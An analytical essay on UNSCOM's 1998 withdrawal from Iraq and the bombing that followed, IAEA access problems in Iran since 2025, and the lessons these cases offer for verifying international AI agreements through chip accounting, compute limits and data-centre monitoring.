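Butler had reason to talk to the government that supplied much of his intelligence, but he made a serious mistake by discussing the wording of his findings with its officials, because that government was preparing to go to war over them. In his memoir, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Annan called Butler's leadership "a gift to Saddam" because it let him claim that he wanted to disarm but UNSCOM made it impossible. Annan called that claim "entirely untrue".

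### The order of 13 December

The United States and Britain ordered their forces on 13 December to attack from the 16th, according to Arms Control Today. Butler had not yet submitted his report. The date also suited American planners. In mid-November, officials told the Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad Must Supply Arms Inventory, U.S. Officials Say* that Ramadan, starting on 19 December, and Christmas had created a de facto deadline for Iraq. (Critics noticed another date too. The House of Representatives was about to vote on impeaching Clinton.)

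The American ambassador told the Council that his government had used force only when diplomacy was evidently exhausted. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote in his memoir that Clinton decided to act after UNSCOM's report. Clinton could have cancelled the order of 13 December, as he had cancelled the November strikes, so the order does not quite refute Blair's account. But if Clinton had already heard Butler's conclusions, he knew what the report was likely to contain.

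The United States and Britain had probably decided to strike if the report was negative, and had good reason to expect that it would be. There is much less evidence that they would have attacked after a favourable one. The US administration's efforts to restrain UNSCOM that summer also count against the idea that it had been seeking war all year.

The timetable nevertheless gave the Council no real chance to choose among Annan's options. Any extra time for Iraq would have run into Ramadan. Britain and the United States also bypassed the Council's other members, though they argued that existing resolutions authorised the strikes.

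### The withdrawal and the bombing

On the evening of 15 December Butler told the Council's president that he was removing all his staff. He gave their safety as the main reason. The IAEA's inspectors left with them because they depended on UNSCOM for transport and supplies. Hamdoon accused Butler of withdrawing the staff without the Council's knowledge. The Council as a whole did not know, although its president did.

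Iraq did not order this withdrawal. The Washington Post reported this correctly at the time, but FAIR, an American media watchdog, counted at least five occasions on which the paper later wrote that Saddam had expelled the inspectors. The New York Times made the same mistake seven times before it printed a correction in February 2000. The error leaves out the decision to bomb, though it is understandable because Iraq had expelled UNSCOM's American staff in November 1997 and shut down inspections in October 1998.

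Operation Desert Fox lasted from 16 to 19 December. American and British forces flew about 650 sorties, fired more than 400 cruise missiles and hit some 100 targets, including palaces, Republican Guard sites, air bases and the Basra oil refinery. The official aim was to "degrade" Iraq's banned weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours. The Pentagon's target list did not include suspected chemical and biological factories. Defense Secretary William Cohen said that planners had avoided buildings that housed both civilian and "inappropriate" activities, to spare civilians.

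He also denied that the United States was trying to destabilise the regime. But when Clinton announced the attack, he said the best way to end the Iraqi threat was "a new Iraqi government", and many of the targets protected both Saddam and any weapons Iraq had.

The bombing killed at least 42 civilians, according to Disarmament Diplomacy, and the American commander, General Anthony Zinni, estimated that it killed 600 to 2,000 members of the Republican Guard. Its effect on weapons is less clear. Blair called it "a limited success". The Iraq Inquiry notes that Condoleezza Rice, later George W. Bush's national security adviser, wrote that by July 2003 the bombing seemed to have done more damage to Iraq's programmes than her government had known. Her account somewhat weakens the argument for invading Iraq because of those programmes.

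### Four years without inspectors

Aziz said on 21 December that "the moment America and Britain launched missiles against Iraq they killed UNSCOM." France proposed replacing UNSCOM with a body that would only monitor Iraq. Aziz refused to discuss monitoring until the Council had lifted sanctions. Thomas Pickering, a senior American diplomat, said Iraq faced "sanctions in perpetuity" until it let inspectors verify its disarmament. Disarmament inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

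UNSCOM lost its monitoring system as well as its right to search buildings. Nobody was left in Baghdad to watch the cameras or check the tags, and its aircraft stopped flying over Iraq. Iraq stopped reporting its imports of dual-use goods and never delivered the declarations due on 15 January 1999. UNSCOM could still ask foreign governments what they knew, but it could no longer compare their answers with what was in the factories.

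When the inspectors left, UNSCOM lost the chance to track Iraq's missile tests. Iraq was testing the Samoud, which had a declared range of 149 kilometres, one less than the legal limit. Until the day they left, UNSCOM's experts were surveying a test site, with Iraq's cooperation, for equipment that could track the missiles in flight. When inspectors returned, they found that a later version exceeded the limit, and they had the missiles destroyed in early 2003.

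Celso Amorim's panel warned in March 1999 that the risk of Iraq rebuilding its programmes would grow the longer inspections remained suspended, IPS reported. The warning was sensible as a statement about risk, but intelligence agencies grew more worried over the following years without getting better evidence. The US Air Force's Air University (2005) describes assessments of Iraq's weapons as in many ways "frozen in time" after the inspectors left. Analysts were still working from UNSCOM's old lists, and no one was on the ground to notice that Iraq was not rebuilding an arsenal.

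Without the bombing in December 1998, inspections would probably have continued as they had the previous month, with most monitoring visits going ahead, few new documents and occasional refusals of entry. UNSCOM could not have certified Iraq's disarmament on those terms, but outsiders would have learned much more about what Iraq was doing than they could from satellites and defectors. The bombing therefore deprived the Council of a great deal of information for a modest military gain, although Iraq might have expelled the inspectors later, as it had threatened to do before.

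### Iran since June 2025

Bombing also interrupted inspections in Iran, which the IAEA carries out under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 June 2025 the agency's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States later joined the attack.

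The inspectors already in Iran moved to a UN compound in Tehran and then left the country. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Britain, France and Germany then restored UN sanctions, and Iran limited inspectors to a few undamaged facilities. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) describes these events. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged nuclear sites again.

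Prospects briefly seemed better in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspections were "going to happen". Iran's deputy foreign minister replied that inspections would be decided only in a final agreement, after progress on ending sanctions, according to DW's *Can inspectors return to Iran's nuclear sites?* (2026). Iraq had argued for years about whether disarmament or sanctions relief should come first.

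By late November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, Francois Murphy reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

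Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). His argument is reasonable for June 2025, when the attack directly prevented an inspection. It is a weaker excuse seventeen months later, because the agency sees no technical reason its inspectors cannot return.

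The gap in knowledge is also more dangerous in Iran than it was in Iraq, where much of what UNSCOM could not find had probably ceased to exist in 1991. Before the June attacks, the IAEA had verified 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for several nuclear weapons if enriched further. Rauf calculates that it could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long. The agency has a better starting figure than UNSCOM usually had, but it can't say where the uranium is or how much of it the attacks scattered.

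Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy chairman, thinks the Iraqi model is relevant to Iran. In his 2026 post *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*, he argues that the war will have to end with intrusive inspections as well as a political agreement. He has in mind the Security Council's 1991 combination of ceasefire terms, an oil embargo and a standing threat of force.

He doubts that anyone could repeat the arrangement. The Security Council is unlikely to agree on it, the IAEA answers to too many governments to satisfy Washington easily, and a purely American inspectorate would lack international support. Inspectors would also have to work among destroyed records, toxic leaks and unexploded bombs, possibly with hostile armed groups nearby. He expects a significant risk of casualties.

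Duelfer's comparison also leaves out an advantage the Council had in April 1991, when coalition troops still occupied part of southern Iraq. He expects that the war with Iran may not need American ground troops, so Iran would be under less pressure to accept such terms. An oil embargo tied to inspection would work only if Iran believed a favourable report would end it.

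## What the Iraqi case implies for inspecting AI

No treaty yet lets international inspectors into AI data centres. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI safety, and that a proposal emerged for the two to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A notification system does not need inspectors, but researchers have already worked out how governments might check compliance with a stricter agreement, such as a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model.

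### What the proposals draw on

Most of this work looks to agreements that states joined voluntarily. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviewed nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls. It singled out the on-site inspections of the US–Soviet START treaties and the right of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague, to make challenge inspections when one member suspects another and requests one. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, adds the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None of them uses UNSCOM as a main precedent.

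Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, treats Iraq as a failure of the IAEA's older inspections. Baker argues that Iraq's near success in building a bomb shocked governments into letting the agency look for undeclared sites. He says little about what inspectors then did inside Iraq, and draws his lessons from the negotiated systems that followed. He finds that the strongest of these systems have had no known major failure, but notes that hardly any state has tested them by trying to cheat.

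### The Uppsala comparisons

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days working in teams with a database of agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Three teams produced results relevant to UNSCOM.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared the inspectors named in 99 verification provisions dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used an international body in 47 per cent of cases. These bodies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states did. The researchers recommend a new AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send people to a site when something looked wrong. Some inspections would start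 automatically, because governments have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected state has a powerful ally.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that international bodies handle 9 of the 13 challenge provisions in the same data, but only 21 per cent of all provisions. The sample is small, and it covers what treaties allow rather than what inspectors have done.

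UNSCOM's chairman could choose a site to inspect without waiting for a government to accuse Iraq. UNSCOM's difficulties began when Iraq refused and the Security Council had to decide what to do. Automatic AI inspections would remove the need for an accusation, but they would not settle how to respond to a refusal.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they check compliance. The score combines six factors, including the number of verification measures, how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections start automatically, using weights the team chose. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.8). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged only 14 points more than the others, so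 danger explains only part of the pattern. The team attributes the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides wanted strict checks and could insist on them.

An explanation based on symmetry fits the US–Soviet treaties but not the Iran deal, under which inspectors checked only Iran. It fits UNSCOM even less, because UNSCOM would presumably have scored well on depth of access despite the complete lack of symmetry between Iraq and the Security Council. Equal powers can get access by offering it in return, but a victor can also simply demand it.

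### Checking what the chips are doing

The most thorough study is an Oxford report of July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. It makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres almost as efficiently as in one big one.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same amount of computing produces a much more capable model.
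- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover even that secret work.

According to the paper, states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Even then, the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain poor. These assessments are judgements rather than the results of trials against a government trying to cheat.

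The proposal's main technical idea is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but it lets the owner prove later that the file has not changed. A data centre would produce commitments as it worked. The inspected state could later supply the full data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and checked. The neutral centre would test the data against the rules and report only the result.

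The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, also describes simpler methods in its *Summary* of March 2026. Inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Outsiders could also work out a chip's rough location from the time a signal takes to reach it and return. To check that nobody is training a large model, inspectors could require activity logs and rerun a sample of the work on machines both sides trust. They could also look for the power use and network traffic typical of training. MIRI is less hopeful about testing the finished models, because AI capabilities are advancing faster than the tests.

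*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. UNSCOM's experience supports this up to a point, since its resident inspectors and fairly basic cameras monitored hundreds of machines. But in 1998 Iraq stopped that monitoring with a single announcement.

None of these authors applies UNSCOM's record to AI. Where the comparisons that follow name no author, they are inferences from the Iraqi evidence.

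### Sales records

UNSCOM could account for Iraq's imported missiles because the Soviet Union supplied an independent count of them. Inspectors might be able to account for AI chips in a similar way, since few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced chips, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the chips.

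*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements. It divided the task into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and concluded that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, however, and Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to the buildings that housed them.

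Sales records would help least with a country that makes its own chips, as China does, because inspectors would rely on that country for the total they were supposed to check. UNSCOM had this problem with the missiles Iraq built itself, which it never accounted for as well as the imported ones.

Baker thinks inspectors could adapt nuclear accounting to chips, with at least three layers of protection against cheating and roughly no more burden than states already accept for nuclear inspections. Krawec considers a compulsory hardware inventory a distant prospect because no international body has the power to demand one. UNSCOM had the power to demand weapons declarations from Iraq, yet it received false ones for years. A compulsory inventory would therefore not be enough unless chip makers also opened their records.

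### An illustrative shortfall of 2,400 chips

UNSCOM could not account for 2 of the 819 imported missiles, or 0.24 per cent. The same share of a declared stock of a million AI chips would be about 2,400 chips.

Suppose someone had 2,400 chips, each matching Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip released in 2022 that can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training used 40 per cent of that capacity, the chips would together perform about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day. The table compares this with limits from four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed. The three lowest limits come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

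| Limit (operations) | What happens above it | Time 2,400 chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Monitoring of the training run | 3 hours |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Ban on further training of an existing model | Just over a day |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban on the training run | 12 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Ban, in a second proposal | 4 months |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Ban, in two other proposals | 33 years |

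A stock of 2,400 chips would be useless for secretly training a model at the highest limit, but in under two weeks it could train one that exceeds the strictest limit. It could also run or modify a powerful model that somebody else had trained. Newer, faster chips would shorten the training times.

A site with 2,400 H100s would use about 2.4 megawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Inspectors would therefore have trouble finding the missing chips, if they still existed. But a gap in the count would be weak evidence of cheating, because chips fail, owners scrap them and inventories contain errors. UNSCOM dug up engine fragments to show that missiles no longer existed. A chip treaty could avoid such searches by requiring owners to keep dead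 chips until an inspector had recorded their serial numbers.

Undeclared chips are a bigger worry. If a state declared a million chips and hid another 100,000, inspectors could account for every declared chip and still miss about forty times as many as in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten's million untraced chips would be about four hundred times as many, though they belong to many owners and nobody has shown that they are hidden. UNSCOM's biological accounts had the same weakness, because without a reliable starting total, even a perfect match with Iraq's figures would have proved little.

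### Logs and copied models

Iraq destroyed weapons in secret and then could not prove it, although the destruction left scrap metal as evidence. A finished training run leaves no similar debris, and the evidence is mostly logs, saved files and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The operator can delete or copy any of these.

The commitments Harack and colleagues propose would make deletion easier to notice. If inspectors already held a commitment to a log, its owner could not pretend the log had never existed. But the method can't recover records from before the equipment was installed. Inspectors would have to rely on a state's own account of much of its earlier AI work, as UNSCOM did when it asked about 1991.

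Copying is a worse problem for inspectors, because watching a government delete a model tells them nothing about other copies. Model weights resemble the seed stocks in Iraq's biological programme more than its missiles, since one small surviving copy is enough to start again. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that detecting a banned training run after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The Iraqi evidence supports this and suggests that inspectors should concentrate on stopping new runs rather than certifying that old models are gone.

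When records are missing, inspectors look to people for information. *Article IX* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would let an international agency interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Harack and colleagues think such methods are quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. UNSCOM had the same problem with Hussein Kamel, who was right about the weapons but made enough other errors to be doubted.

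### Data centres with more than one use

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that dual use is a harder problem for AI than for chemical weapons. They write that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous rather than whether a substance was present.

Besides testing for agents such as sarin, UNSCOM had to decide what growth media, fermenters and pesticide plants were for. It did this best when the quantities were implausibly large for civilian use, and much less well when the discrepancy was small. AI inspectors might likewise notice a huge undeclared training run, but a developer could easily explain a slightly oversized one as ordinary commercial work.

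The cameras at Al-Hakam could discourage new anthrax production but could not reveal what the plant had been for. Similarly, monitoring a data centre's power and network traffic could deter a forbidden run without showing what a permitted run had produced.

Inspectors also need to understand what they are looking at. SIPRI (2023), in its lessons from nuclear disarmament inspections, calls for inspectors with broad industrial experience. UNSCOM borrowed such people from governments, which led to suspicions of spying. AI inspectors would be expensive to hire directly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put IAEA and OPCW salaries at $80,000–130,000 a year, against $500,000–3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. They also expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months, so an inspector's knowledge would soon be out of date.

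### Secrets unrelated to the violation

Iraq had reasons to keep inspectors away from Saddam's bodyguards even after its weapons were gone. Data centres hold comparable secrets. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A rival could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power even from routine technical records, such as how often chips break down.

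He describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying makes a state restrict access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. UNSCOM and Iraq went through a very similar cycle after 1995. The Iraqi case also suggests that if a state turns inspectors away from a military data centre, the refusal is weak evidence that it is breaking an AI agreement, because a compliant state might well do the same.

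Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. The Iraqi case strongly supports this advice, because UNSCOM could not investigate how Iraq hid weapons without also learning how Saddam was guarded.

Monitoring devices for AI could be built into advanced chips or attached to the network. Nobody can fully check the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a state would struggle to rule out hidden functions in a device built into one. Simpler devices attached to the network could come from a factory that both sides had checked. Given the reports of antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays, the simpler devices look like the better choice, even if they can do less.

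Proposals for inspecting AI implicitly disagree on how much secrecy to concede at the start. Baker recommends beginning with a limited system that governments can strengthen later, which is how nuclear inspection developed. But SIPRI warns that inspectors find it hard to recover rights they have given away. Iraq's repeated disputes with UNSCOM over inspectors' nationalities illustrate the risk. The first AI agreement could follow both pieces of advice by covering few sites without promising any site a permanent exemption.

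### Relief that has to be believed

Iraq had to believe that disarmament would end the oil embargo, and it gradually stopped believing this. In an agreement between rival AI powers, the main reward would be limits on the other side too. Each government would have to trust that its rival was complying and that a good inspection report would settle the matter.

Daley thinks opponents at home could prevent that by treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that the agreement was worthless. He wants the parties to define a serious breach and its consequences in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the response to violations. Iraq's experience suggests that the parties should also define in advance how much unexplained material they will tolerate and what a state gets for partial compliance. The Security Council defined neither, so two missing missiles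 and a roomful of missing papers could keep the whole oil ban in place.

The IAEA handles uncertainty more calmly in most countries. Baker reports that for 2021 it had not finished checking for undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states under its strongest inspection rules. Few people treated those states as suspects. But the IAEA could leave the question open partly because no decision to lift an embargo depended on the answer. An article on the Iraqi inspections in The Conversation argues that inspectors needed collective political decisions on what counted as satisfactory compliance, as well as technical systems.

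Reciprocity would not help a smaller country that joined under pressure. If a US–Chinese coalition denied it chips until it accepted inspection, the country would want to know exactly what would restore the supply, and whether either power could block shipments for other reasons. That would be very close to the argument over paragraph 22.

### Two readings of the comparison

On an optimistic reading, AI is easier to inspect than Iraq was. UNSCOM spent years looking for papers that were few enough to store in a chicken house. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide one with 100,000, though they can't rule it out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one suggested hiding place, the seabed, and whether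 heat, sound or images would reveal a site there. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether training leading models at such sites is feasible.

On a pessimistic reading, software is easier to hide than missiles. A missile is eleven metres long and useless without its launcher, fuel and crew, while anyone with a drive and enough chips can copy and run a model. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container and need no distinctive cooling equipment. If algorithms keep improving, smaller sites will become dangerous. If developers can spread training across those sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, inspectors may have no large building to find.

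Each reading is right about a different stage. Inspectors have a good chance of detecting a very large training run while it is under way, but a poor chance of finding a model after someone has copied it. An agreement that mainly slowed the training of larger models would therefore be much easier to check than one that required states to give up models they already had. Checking the first kind of agreement would resemble UNSCOM's monitoring of factories, which worked fairly well while Iraq allowed it, while checking the second would resemble its search for documents.

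### Who could impose it

The largest difference is political. The Security Council could order Iraq to accept inspectors because Iraq had lost a war and had no veto. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, have suffered no such defeat and can each veto a Council resolution, so nobody could order them to accept inspectors in the same way.

The United States and China would have to negotiate access, as Washington and Moscow did for missiles. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers look for methods both countries could accept. They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs of compliance and computing infrastructure, and say that finding workable arrangements will take more research, testing and consultation with governments and industry.

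Negotiated inspectors would start with fewer rights than UNSCOM had, but their hosts would have more reason to let them stay, because a government that expelled them would lose information about its rival. UNSCOM gave Iraq no such information. This incentive would be weaker for a government that thought it was about to win the race. Daley concedes that if a lead in AI could bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country would have little incentive to accept monitoring.
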